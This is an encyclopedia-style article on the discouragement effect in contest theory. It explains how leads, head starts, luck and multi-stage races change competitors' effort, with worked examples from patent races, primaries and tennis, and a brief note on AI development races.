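# The discouragement effect: when a large lead makes competitors give up

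## What a contest is, and what a large lead is said to do

The discouragement effect is the tendency of a competitor that is behind, or weaker, to cut its effort, sometimes to nothing, because more effort would add too little to its chance of winning. The term comes from contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which every participant spends something it cannot get back. Economists have looked for the effect in patent races, primary elections and golf tournaments. People now ask whether it also occurs among the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where a few projects lead and many others trail.

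### Effort, prize and rule

A tennis match is a contest. Both players train for months and exhaust themselves on the day, and the loser gets none of that back. Two firms racing for the same patent are also in a contest. The first to finish collects the profits, and the other can't recover its laboratory budget. Economists call whatever a player puts in "effort", whether it is money, labour, computing power or time. The prize is whatever the winner gets, and it may be worth more to one player than to the other. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, defines a player's payoff as the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the effort.

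The last part of a contest is the rule that turns efforts into chances of winning, which economists call the contest success function. They mostly use three versions of it. Suppose one firm spends $30 million on a patent and its rival spends $10 million.

- In a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning is its share of total effort, as with lottery tickets. The bigger spender wins three times in four.
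- In an all-pay auction the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. The smaller spender loses its $10 million and has no chance at all.
- In a rank-order tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, luck adds to or subtracts from each player's effort, and the best result wins. The bigger spender usually wins, and how often depends on the size of the luck.

A single formula covers both the lottery and the auction. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) raises each player's effort to a power *r* before computing the shares. With *r* = 1 the contest is the plain lottery. With *r* = 2 the $30 million firm wins nine times in ten, and as *r* grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction. The value of *r* measures how decisive a small advantage in spending is, and much of what follows depends on it. Konrad finds that discouragement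 is strongest in the all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. Luck also weakens incentives, since players have little reason to try hard when chance settles the result, and Sheremeta reports that laboratory experiments support this.

Most real contests have several stages, and tennis contains the two standard kinds. A men's final at Wimbledon is a race, because the first player to win three sets takes the match. At two sets to none, the player ahead needs one more set and the player behind needs three in a row. A game that has reached deuce is a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting two points ahead and the score can swing back and forth until one does. In both kinds, a player who thinks ahead compares the continuation value after winning the next stage with the continuation value after losing it. The continuation value is what the player can expect to gain from then on, minus the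 effort still to come. If the two values are almost the same, the player has little reason to try hard to win the stage.

### Where the term comes from

The idea came out of the economics of patents. In many of the early models, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of a discovery, so no firm could be ahead, and all of them competed hard until one won. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied firms that accumulate experience. In their simplest model, two firms cannot both expect a profit if both stay in until the discovery, and the firm that starts later can never overtake the other in experience. The later firm then drops out at once, however short the delay, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. They called this ε-preemption, where ε stands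 for an arbitrarily small quantity. When they let the follower jump ahead through a lucky early result, which they called leapfrogging, staying in could be profitable for the follower.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about technical progress. In this model, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap between them narrows.

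Konrad's essay of 2010 argued that one pattern runs through races, tugs-of-war, knockout tournaments and repeated fights over who holds an office or an asset. He mentions the name "discouragement effect" as one already in use, but he applied it more widely than most people do now. One example is a semi-final between two equally good players, with a lottery-type final to follow. Each finalist would win the final half the time but would spend a quarter of the prize trying, so a place in the final is worth only a quarter of the prize, and the semi-finalists hold back accordingly. The prospect of that spending discourages them, although neither is behind. Konrad used the same reasoning to explain why lobbyists spend so little compared with the sums at stake, since whoever wins a privilege has to defend it again later. The journal version of the essay appeared in 2012 as *Dynamic Contests and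 the Discouragement Effect*.

The economists Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin challenged this view in a 2020 working paper, *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*. They argued that the effect has no robust basis in theory for single-stage contests, because reasonable models can give the opposite result. They treated multi-stage contests separately, but suspected that discouragement there also depends on the choice of model. A journal published the paper in September 2025.

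### Four claims under one name

Part of the dispute is about words. People who write about the discouragement effect may mean any of four things, usually by comparison with a contest between equals:

- the laggard (the player who is behind) spends less;
- the leader, with less to fear, then relaxes too;
- the two of them together spend less;
- the laggard leaves the contest.

Sheremeta's definition of the discouragement effect includes both a cut in the laggard's effort and a fall in total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin quote an account from *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) as the common wisdom. In that account, the weaker player cuts back because chasing the stronger one is not worth the effort, and the stronger player may then ease off as well. These steps are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence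 for the others, even though each seems to lead naturally to the next.

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) describes laboratory lottery contests between players of unequal ability. Subjects spent as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal one, but less against a stronger one.

In a patent race, a lead can make the follower slow down and the leader speed up. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, modelled two firms that must each complete two phases, research and then development, and can see whether the other has finished the first. A firm that moves ahead may be able to slow down because its rival does, but it is also nearer the prize, which makes each further month of work more valuable. In most of their simulations in which the follower stayed in, the leader sped up after taking the lead. The follower usually cut its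 spending and did not increase it in any simulation, although Grossman and Shapiro could not rule out an increase in principle. It tended to quit when the fixed costs of staying in were high or the prize was small.

The effect on total effort depends on how much each competitor changes its own effort. If a laggard cuts its spending from 10 to 6 while the leader raises its spending from 10 to 15, the laggard is discouraged but total effort rises. The leader also may not change its effort when the laggard quits. In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, firms can only do research at a fixed rate or stop, so the leader continues at the same pace after its rival leaves.

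Effort is also hard to observe outside the laboratory. Sheremeta points out that researchers studying real competitions observe performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. A tennis player who is two sets down and loses the third may have stopped trying, but he may also just be the worse player, and he probably is, since he lost the first two.

### Three kinds of lead

That example runs together two different ways of being ahead, and a third is easy to confuse with both.

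One player may have greater ability than another, or may value the prize more. A player with a strong serve wins more points with the same effort, and a firm with better chemists makes more progress per dollar. A firm that can sell a drug in more countries has more to gain from the patent. These advantages last for the whole contest, and the weaker side cannot remove them by winning a stage.

A head start is progress that counts toward winning and that the leader does not have to make again. In the patent race of Fudenberg and colleagues, it is the experience that one firm gathers before the other enters. In a lottery contest, it would be a handful of free tickets. Contrary to the usual account, the free tickets do not discourage the opponent in one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples. The player who has them buys that many fewer, and the opponent buys exactly as many as before.

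A player earns a lead in stages during the contest and can lose it again. Two players of identical ability can be at two sets to none after a few lucky points. In Konrad's analysis of races, discouragement arises even when the players are identical, because the player ahead is one set from the prize, while winning the next set would only keep the other player in the match.

A real competitor may have all three advantages. An AI developer may have better engineers than its rivals, a stock of data and trained models from earlier years, and the first customers in a new market. The source of the lead matters to a rival deciding whether to continue, because the rival can sometimes win back a market but may be unable to match an advantage in ability.

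### What a laggard can do

A competitor who is behind has three broad options. They can try less, or even quit, or they can work harder to catch up. They can also gamble, which to economists means choosing a method with more variable results because only a lucky result can still win.

In some models, players work harder when they are far behind, though this sounds like the least rational of these responses. In *Fighting for Lemons*, Beccuti and Möller (2020) studied contests in which each player has private information about what the prize is worth, and found that this information helps encourage players who have fallen behind.

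In the contests described so far, a player decides only how much to spend or whether to stay in. A player who is behind may also be able to gamble. A tennis player who is two sets down can start to aim for the lines, which will produce more errors and also more outright winners. On average he may do worse than with his normal game, but he was going to lose with his normal game. A firm that trails in a patent race can likewise drop the standard approach for a long shot. Lottery and all-pay auction models leave out this option, so we need a different kind of model to predict whether a laggard will quit or gamble.

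For AI, the distinction matters beyond the contest itself. A tennis player who aims for the lines and misses bears the whole loss. An AI project that is far behind may gamble by skipping safety work to move faster or save money. This raises the risk of an accident, and much of the damage could fall on people who never entered the race. A far-behind project that quits adds no such risk. If it stays in on a smaller budget, the risk is harder to judge, because it could cut safety testing.

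If the leader relaxes when a rival gives up, it has more time to test its systems. It doesn't gain that time if it speeds up after pulling ahead, as the leader does in most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations.

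## One-shot contests between a strong and a weak player

The simplest contest has one stage, in which two players choose their efforts without seeing each other's choice. Each knows what the prize is worth to both of them. In equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own effort. Economists measure discouragement by comparing the equilibrium efforts of equal players with those of unequal players.

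### A Tullock contest for a prize of unequal value

Suppose two firms compete for a patent under the plain lottery rule. The patent is worth v₁ to the strong firm and v₂ to the weak one, and they spend e₁ and e₂. The strong firm expects to gain

v₁ × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁.

It should go on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by e₂/(e₁ + e₂)², so it stops where v₁e₂ = (e₁ + e₂)². By the same reasoning the weak firm stops where v₂e₁ = (e₁ + e₂)². The right-hand sides are identical, so v₁e₂ = v₂e₁, which means that the firms spend in proportion to what the patent is worth to them. Substituting this back gives

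e₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and e₂ = v₂²v₁/(v₁ + v₂)².

With values in millions of dollars, the results are:

| Value to strong / weak firm | Strong firm spends | Weak firm spends | Total | Weak firm's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 / 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 100 / 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 9% |

Both firms cut back as the gap widens, and the weak one cuts back much further, but it always spends something. Suppose it spent nothing while the strong firm spent 8.3 million. Its first dollar would then add about $1.20 to its expected prize (10 divided by 8.3), so spending it would be worthwhile. The first dollar is worth spending at any gap, because the strong firm's equilibrium effort is always smaller than the weak firm's value.

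The weak firm retreats because its best reply rises and then falls as its rival spends more. A firm that values the patent at 100 does best to spend √(100e) − e when its rival spends e. That is 16 when the rival spends 4, 25 when it spends 25, 16 when it spends 64, and nothing when it spends 100. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, found the same hump in a large family of contests with noisy results, provided that either player could reproduce the other's spread of results by choosing the right effort. The favourite, the player more likely to win, is on the rising side of the hump and tries harder when its rival does, while the underdog is on the falling side and cuts back.

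A favourite can exploit this by spending first and in public. Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that favourites have a reason to overspend when rivals can see it, and Kirkegaard extended the result to his wider family of contests. In the lottery contest, this can make the weak player give up entirely. With values of 100 and 50, the strong firm's best public commitment is 50. The weak firm's best reply is then √(50 × 50) − 50, which is zero. The strong firm gets the patent for 50 and keeps a gain of 50, against an expected 44.4 when both firms choose at once. So the result in the table, where the weak player keeps competing, depends on that player not seeing the strong player's effort before choosing its own.

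### The all-pay auction, where the weak player quits some of the time

Suppose now that the higher spender always wins, and that the prize is worth 100 to the strong firm and 50 to the weak one. If the weak firm knew that its rival would spend 20, it would spend 21 and win. The strong firm would then prefer 22, and so on up to 50, where the weak firm would rather spend nothing. But if the weak firm spent nothing, the strong firm would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the two would start outspending each other again. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so each firm has to choose its spending unpredictably.

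In equilibrium the strong firm picks an amount between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The weak firm spends nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, here one half, and otherwise also picks an amount between 0 and 50. A weak firm that spends 30 wins 60% of the time, which is worth 30 to it, so its expected gain is zero. The same is true of staying out or spending any other amount up to 50, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. A strong firm that spends 30 wins whenever the weak firm stays out (50%) or spends less than 30 (another 30%), so its expected gain is 80 − 30 = 50. If it spends 50, it wins for certain and again gains 50.

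On average the strong firm spends 25 and the weak firm 12.5, for a total of 37.5. Two firms that both valued the patent at 100 would spend 50 each, so the inequality cuts total effort by more than 60%. In the lottery contest, the same inequality cuts it by a third. If the firms value the patent at 100 and 10, the weak firm stays out nine times in ten.

The two rules also have different effects when the strong firm's value rises from 100 to 1,000 and the weak firm's stays at 50. In the lottery contest, the strong firm roughly doubles its spending, from 22.2 to 45.4, and total effort rises. In the all-pay auction, the strong firm still spends 25 on average, because it never needs to spend more than 50 to be sure of winning, and the weak firm's average falls to 1.25.

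An organiser who wants more effort may therefore do better to exclude the strongest player. Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed this for all-pay auctions in 1993 and called it the exclusion principle. Suppose three firms value a prize at 1,000, 60 and 50. The third stays out and the other two spend about 32 between them. If the organiser bars the first firm, the remaining two spend about 46. The principle does not hold in every contest where luck affects the outcome. Kirkegaard cites one in which the organiser may gain by excluding a weaker player.

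### Head starts

Let the prize be worth 1 to both players, and let the head start h be the amount the laggard would have to spend to draw level. A head start of h = 0.2 is then worth a fifth of the prize.

In the all-pay auction a laggard that spends less than h gains nothing by it. So it either stays out or spends more than h. In equilibrium:

- the laggard stays out with probability h, and otherwise picks an amount between h and 1;
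- the leader adds nothing with probability h, and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 1 − h.

A laggard that spends b wins if the leader adds less than b − h, which happens with probability h + (b − h) = b, so the laggard's expected gain is zero whatever it spends. A leader that adds x wins with probability h + x, so its expected gain is always h. On average, the leader spends (1 − h)²/2 and the laggard spends (1 − h²)/2, which is more than the leader at every head start between 0 and 1. Together they spend 1 − h, so each dollar of head start reduces total spending by a dollar.

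In the Tullock contest, the head start is a stock of h free tickets. Without it, each player would spend 1/4. When h is below 1/4, the leader spends 1/4 − h and the laggard still spends 1/4, so both hold the same number of tickets and the laggard still wins half the time. When h is above 1/4, the leader spends nothing and the laggard faces a fixed stock of h tickets. The laggard's best reply is √h − h, the same hump-shaped curve as before with the prize set to 1, and it reaches zero at h = 1. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) solves the lottery contest with head starts for any number of players, and its formula gives these amounts for two.

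For a prize of 100, the average efforts are:

| Head start | Lottery: leader | Lottery: laggard | All-pay: leader | All-pay: laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 28.1 | 46.9 |
| 64 | 0 | 16 | 6.5 | 29.5 |
| 81 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small head start reduces the leader's effort but hardly affects the laggard's. With a head start of 10, the leader cuts its effort by 40% in the lottery and 19% in the auction, while the laggard's effort doesn't change in the lottery and falls by 1% in the auction. This reverses the usual account, in which the weaker player gives up first and the stronger one then eases off. The laggard cuts its effort substantially only when the head start is large, and by then the leader has little left to cut.

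In the auction, the laggard either stays out or spends heavily, which its average spending doesn't show. When its rival has a head start of 64, the laggard stays out 64% of the time. When it does compete, it spends 82 on average, far more than the 50 it would spend against an equal.

In both contests, the laggard gives up once the head start is as large as the value of the prize. In the auction, it would have to spend the prize's full value just to draw level. In the lottery, its first dollar would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. If the prize is worth less to the laggard than to the leader, the laggard gives up once the head start reaches the laggard's own value. In the earlier patent contest, a weak firm that valued the patent at 10 kept spending against a rival that valued it at 100. A head start of 10 for the rival would make the weak firm stop.

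These results assume that each player knows what the prize is worth to the other. In *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*, Seel and Wasser (2014) let each player know only its own value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a head start of 0.16, leaders and laggards who value the prize at less than 0.4 make no effort. A laggard who values it at 0.8 raises its effort from 0.32 to 0.40, while a leader with the same value cuts its effort to 0.24. So the head start discourages laggards who value the prize little, but makes those who value it highly try harder. Total effort falls by about 6%. The higher of the two efforts, which matters to an organiser who will use only the best entry, rises by only about 1% according to their formula.

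A player so far behind that she is close to quitting can also be the one who spends the most. Franke and colleagues found that an organiser gets the most effort out of an all-pay auction by giving a weaker player a head start equal to the prize's value to the strongest player. With suitable weights on the bids and ties settled in her favour, the strongest player then spends that full value to win. If the head start were any larger, she would spend nothing.

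### How luck changes the effect

Luck works in the lottery contest much as it does in research. In a version that Kirkegaard adapts from Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee, each unit of effort gives a player one random draw, such as one idea, and the player with the best single draw wins. If one firm spends $30 million and gets thirty ideas, while its rival spends $10 million and gets ten, each of the forty ideas is equally likely to be the best. The weak player still makes some effort because even one idea might win.

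The exponent *r* in the general Tullock formula sets how much luck there is, and below 1 there is more luck than in the plain lottery. Suppose two players both value the prize at 100, but one is four times as able, so each unit of its effort counts as four. In March and Sahm's version of this contest, with *r* = 1, both players choose the same effort, since the stronger one can win just as often with less. Each player's effort is 25 against an equal and 16 in the unequal contest, a cut of 36%. With *r* = 0.5, the extra luck lowers effort to 12.5 against an equal and 11.1 in the unequal contest, but inequality matters less, cutting effort by only 11%.

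Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournaments show the reason. Extra effort changes the winner only when luck has almost exactly cancelled the leader's advantage, so the incentive to try depends on how likely such a close finish is. Drugov and Ryvkin write this as a formula in which each player's effort rises with the probability density of the luck at the size of the gap. If luck follows a bell curve, and the cost of effort rises steeply enough that neither player prefers to quit, a lead of ten points has these effects (effort between equals with the least luck is set at 100):

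| Typical size of luck (standard deviation) | Effort between equals | Effort with a ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 14 |
| 10 points | 50 | 30 |
| 20 points | 25 | 22 |

Luck always lowers effort between equal players, but some luck raises effort between unequal ones, because without it the stronger player is certain to win. Effort in the unequal contest is highest when luck typically moves the result by as much as the lead. The size of a lead therefore matters only relative to luck, so a ten-point lead is close to decisive when luck moves results by five points but a modest advantage when luck moves them by twenty.

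The effect of a lead also depends on how luck is distributed. If every swing of up to fifteen points in either direction is equally likely and larger swings never happen, a close finish is just as likely with a lead of five points as with a lead of ten, so neither lead changes anyone's effort. As the lead nears fifteen points, the trailing player's chance of winning becomes too small to justify the effort, and it quits. If luck follows a bell curve instead, each extra point of lead reduces effort.

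### Does inequality reduce total effort?

In the lottery contest, total effort fell when the weak firm became weaker but rose when the strong firm became stronger. The usual account implies that inequality lowers total effort, which would give organisers who want more effort a reason to help the weaker side. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, give handicaps in golf and horse racing as examples of such help.

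Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the usual story fits only one widely used model of a one-shot contest, or two if we count a mathematically similar model separately. They divide the models by whether total effort changes when two equal players both become stronger. Total effort stays the same in models with relative types. For example, if both players in a lottery contest become twice as able, their chances of winning and their efforts don't change. In models with absolute types, total effort does change, as when the prize becomes twice as valuable to both players and both spend twice as much.

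With relative types, under mild conditions, greater inequality either always raises total effort or always lowers it, depending on the model. Their main example is a Lazear-Rosen tournament with a prize of 1 in which every amount of luck within a certain range is equally likely. An advantage multiplies the strong player's effort and divides the weak player's effort by the same factor. If the factor is t and effort costs half its square, the strong player's effort is t and the weak player's is 1/t. Their sum, t + 1/t, is smallest when t = 1, so any inequality raises total effort.

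The algebra is correct, but Drugov and Ryvkin assume that both players take part. At the cost they chose, the weak player would do better to spend nothing, because for any t above 1 it would expect to lose money. The example works if effort costs more. If it costs ten times as much and t is 2, the strong player chooses an effort of 0.2 and the weak player 0.05, and both expect to gain. Two equal players would each choose 0.1, so the advantage raises total effort from 0.2 to 0.25. The weak player still cuts its effort in half, and its chance of winning falls to one in eight.

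With absolute types, whether inequality discourages effort depends on which equal contest we use for comparison. In a lottery contest with unequal prize values, total effort is half the harmonic mean of the two values, an average that leans toward the smaller one. For values of 100 and 50, the harmonic mean is 66.7 and total effort is 33.3. If both players valued the prize at 75, the ordinary average, total effort would be 37.5, so inequality seems to discourage effort. If both valued it at 60, total effort would be 30, so inequality seems to encourage it. Moving from either equal contest to the unequal one makes one player stronger and the other weaker, and neither comparison is obviously the right one. Drugov and Ryvkin show that for the common ways of averaging, an economist can always find one comparison that gives discouragement and another that gives encouragement.

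The effect of inequality on total effort can also depend on the shape of the cost-of-effort curve. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Ryvkin that, in lottery contests, inequality raises total effort when the curve is fairly flat and lowers it when the curve is steep.

The usual story fares better as an account of what each player does. In Kirkegaard's family of noisy contests, when either player could match the other's spread of results, three patterns hold whatever the exact form of the luck:

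- if the two players have exactly the same options, each works hardest when its chance of winning is one half;
- if the underdog becomes weaker, both players work less;
- if the favourite becomes stronger, the favourite works more and the underdog works less.

He found, as Drugov and Ryvkin did, that total effort can still rise or fall. The patterns may not hold when one player's results vary differently from the other's, for instance when one firm's products are usually ordinary but occasionally brilliant.

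The effect of unequal strength also depends on the number of players and prizes. In a Lazear-Rosen tournament with two players, one prize and strength that adds to a player's result, both players choose the same effort however unequal they are. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, studied the same kind of tournament with three or more players. When only the best result wins a prize, stronger players work harder than weaker ones. When everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize, weaker players work harder, because they are the ones in danger of finishing last and their effort has the most effect on the outcome.

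Drugov and Ryvkin show that inequality between players does not always lower total effort in one-shot contests. This removes the simplest economic case for levelling the playing field, which is that doing so always produces more effort. They write that a model that predicts discouragement may still fit a given competition, and that people may lose heart for psychological reasons the standard models leave out. The evidence they cite on how athletes perform against superstars is mixed, as are the laboratory results that Chowdhury and colleagues review.

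Their argument also doesn't affect the results on quitting. Drugov and Ryvkin study contests in which each player's last dollar of effort brings in exactly one dollar. This excludes the all-pay auction, where players randomise, and any contest in which the laggard spends nothing because even its first dollar would bring in less than a dollar. A laggard facing a head start as large as the prize spends nothing under both the lottery and the auction rule. Whether it quits depends on how much it would cost to draw level compared with what the prize is worth to it, not on how we define inequality or add up effort.

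## Races of several stages

In a one-shot contest, each player knows what winning is worth. A player who wins one stage of a race usually gets only a better position, and the value of that position depends on how hard both players will compete afterward. Two players of equal ability who want the final prize equally can therefore have very different incentives to win the next stage.

Economists solve a race backward, starting with the last possible stage and using the result to value the stage before it, and so on to the first. At each stage, a player's stake is the difference between its continuation values after a win and after a loss. This stake has the same role as the prize in a one-shot contest.

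### A race with lottery stages

Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, solved such a race to explain how American presidential candidates spend their money. In their simplest example, two candidates compete in three states, one after another, and the first to win two states takes a nomination worth 1 to each of them. Each state is a plain lottery contest. Working backward:

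- **One win each.** The last state decides everything, so it is a one-shot contest for a prize of 1. Each candidate spends 1/4, wins half the time, and expects to gain 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
- **One win to none.** The leader gets 1 by winning the second state and a tie worth 1/4 by losing it, so its stake is 3/4. The laggard gets the tie by winning and nothing by losing, so its stake is 1/4. The formula for a prize of unequal value then gives spending of 9/64 (0.141) for the leader and 3/64 (0.047) for the laggard. The leader wins the state three times in four. Its continuation value is 43/64 and the laggard's is 1/64.
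- **The first state.** The winner moves to a position worth 43/64 and the loser to one worth 1/64. Each candidate has a stake of 42/64 and spends a quarter of it, or 0.164.

The laggard spends little in the second state because a win would only bring a tie, which is expensive to break. If a free coin toss settled ties, a tie would be worth 1/2 to each candidate. Both would then have a stake of 1/2 in the second state, and the laggard would spend as much as the leader. The whole gap in their spending therefore comes from what they would have to spend on the tie-break.

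The same arithmetic works for a race to three wins:

| Wins still needed: leader / laggard | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Laggard wins the stage | Laggard wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 / 3 | 0.791 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.027 | 19% | 10% |
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 / 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 25% | 12.5% |
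| 1 / 3 | 0.328 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 4.5% | 0.6% |

When a laggard needs three wins and its rival needs one, winning the next stage only moves the laggard to a position worth 1/64 of the prize, so it spends about 0.07% of the prize. The leader now has little to fear and spends about an eighth of what it spent when it led by one win to none. In longer races the laggard cuts its spending further. Klumpp and Polborn calculate that a candidate who has lost the first three states spends about 1/5000 of what the leader spends. The laggard always spends something, because under the lottery rule the first dollar is always worth spending.

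Most of the money therefore goes into the early states. In a race of 99 states, each candidate spends 0.178 in the first one, 56% of their expected total, and the winner of that state takes the nomination about nine times in ten. Klumpp and Polborn compare this with the Republican primaries of 1980, when George Bush and Ronald Reagan spent about three-quarters of their budgets in states that voted before 31 March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. The model fits this pattern, but so do other explanations. Some political scientists think voters enjoy backing a winner, and some economists think later voters treat early results as information about the candidates.

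The stages also affect total effort. In the three-state race, the two candidates together spend 0.64 of the prize's value on average, against 0.5 in a single lottery contest for the same prize. Discouragement after the first state is severe, but the extra spending in that state to avoid falling behind more than offsets it. If all three states voted on the same day, nobody would know who was behind, and the candidates would spend 0.75. With seven or more states voting on the same day, they would spend the prize's whole value on average, while spending stays near 0.63 when states vote in sequence, however many there are.

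### What the leader does after pulling ahead

In the lottery race, the candidate who wins the first of three states cuts its spending from 0.164 to 0.141. Its stake rises from 0.656 to 0.75 because it is closer to the prize, but its rival also spends less, so the leader's last dollar adds less to its chance of winning.

When luck matters more, the laggard retreats less, and the leader's stronger motive to finish the race can outweigh the relief from that retreat. Klumpp and Polborn also solved the race with *r* = 0.5 in the general Tullock formula. Each candidate spends 0.067 in the first of three states. In the second state, the winner of the first raises its spending to 0.077 and the loser cuts its own to 0.046. The laggard wins the second state 44% of the time, rather than 25% with *r* = 1, and the nomination 22% of the time rather than 12.5%.

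Grossman and Shapiro found that both firms in their patent race do more research if the follower catches up with the leader. Both candidates here also increase their spending, to 0.125 each, when the follower ties the contest at one win each.

Harris and Vickers looked for such patterns in their 1987 paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*. Their main model is a tug-of-war, in which a single number, the gap between the players, describes the state of play. At each stage both players choose their efforts at the same time, and these efforts determine each one's chance of winning the stage. The leader works harder than the follower, and both ease off as the gap grows. Their second model is a race, in which each player has its own distance to the finish, so the state of play takes two numbers. There the same results hold only under certain conditions.

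The lottery race with *r* = 0.5 shows why the discouragement effect needs extra conditions in a race. When one candidate wins the first state, the gap between the candidates grows, but so does the leader's effort, because the win also brings the leader closer to the finish. In a tug-of-war, the lead and the distance to victory always change by the same amount. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later paper, recasts the 1987 model in continuous time and lets the players differ in strength. It also finds a discouragement effect in the cases with exact solutions.

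### All-pay stages

If the highest spender wins each stage for certain, a player who falls behind gives up entirely. Konrad's example is a race to three wins between equal players, such as a men's final at Wimbledon, with a prize of 1. When each needs one more set, the last set is an all-pay auction. Each player spends 1/2 on average, so their combined spending equals the prize and both expect to gain nothing.

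Now suppose that the leader needs one more set and the laggard needs two. The laggard gets nothing if it loses the next set, and winning would only bring a tie, which is also worth nothing. It has no reason to make an effort, so the leader wins the prize without any effort either. Being one set ahead is therefore worth the full prize.

This makes players fight as hard at earlier ties as they would in the last set. When each player needs two more sets, the winner of the next one gets a position worth 1 and the loser gets a position worth 0. The same reasoning applies when each needs three, so the first set decides the match and the loser gives up the rest. A player who falls behind quits because the fight at a tie takes so much effort, and that fight takes so much effort because whoever loses it will quit.

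When the players are equal, their combined effort equals the value of the prize on average, and all of it comes in the first stage. Discouragement therefore doesn't reduce total effort here. Someone who watched only the later stages would see no effort and could easily conclude that the contest had failed to motivate anyone.

In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, the players take turns to move, and a rival can affect the eventual winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress.

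How far a player must fall behind before giving up depends on how much it values the prize relative to its rival. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock 2006; journal version 2009) solves the all-pay race for any two values of the prize. If single stages carry no prizes, the result implies that a trailing player who needs m more wins, against a rival who needs n, gives up when m − 1 is at least n times the ratio of the player's value to the rival's.

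If the players are equal, this means that a player gives up as soon as it is one stage behind. Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to the trailing player and 40 to the leader, and the leader needs one more win. The trailing player then gives up only if it needs four or more wins. If it needs two, it is still the favourite, because winning the next stage would bring it to a tie worth 100 − 40 = 60, while the leader is competing for only 40. The trailing player wins that stage two times in three and the tie-break four times in five, so it wins the race 53% of the time.

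A cost advantage works the same way. When there are no stage prizes, a player whose effort costs half as much per unit behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly. So to predict whether a laggard will quit in this model, we need to know how much each side values the prize and what its effort costs, as well as the score.

Because players cannot recover what they have already spent, a player in a close race can also end up spending more than the prize is worth. Konrad and Kovenock consider a race to *n* wins between two players who value the prize slightly differently. If the player with the lower value keeps going one win ahead and the other keeps drawing level, a single player's spending can approach *n* times the prize. Such races are rare because one win usually decides the outcome, and on average the two players' combined spending never exceeds the higher of their two values.

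### Prizes for single stages

Real competitors often get something for winning a stage. Konrad mentions that a tennis player may prefer losing a final 3–2 to losing it 3–0. A Formula 1 team gets money and publicity for a single Grand Prix, and a research firm that completes one stage of a project may learn something useful for its other products.

Konrad and Kovenock added such stage prizes to the all-pay race. If the final prize is worth 100 to both players and each stage carries a prize of 10, the results are:

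| Gap | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Total spending on the stage | Laggard's chance of winning the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tie) | 110 | 110 | 110 | 50% |
| One win | 110 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| Two wins or more | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The laggard never stops trying, because it can always win 10. It does worst when it is only one win behind, because the leader would then lose its whole advantage by losing the stage, and so has 110 at stake. When the leader is two wins ahead, it can lose a stage and still be ahead, so both players compete on equal terms for only the 10.

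Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a player who is far behind may still catch up with considerable probability. This is true of the next stage, but the player's chance of winning the whole race can remain small. In a race to three wins, a player trailing 2–0 has to win an even stage, then a stage in which its chance is 4.5%, then the tie-break, so its chance of winning the final prize is about 1%. If the stage prize were as large as the final prize, that chance would be about 6%. Longer races give the trailing player more attempts. A firm that is far behind may keep a full research team at work without expecting to win the race, because the stage prizes pay for the team.

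An organiser with a fixed budget has to take stage prizes out of the final prize. Sela and Tsahi, in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, found that moving money to the stages makes no difference to expected total effort when the players are equal. When one player is stronger, the organiser gets more effort by putting some of the money into the first stage, the second, or both.

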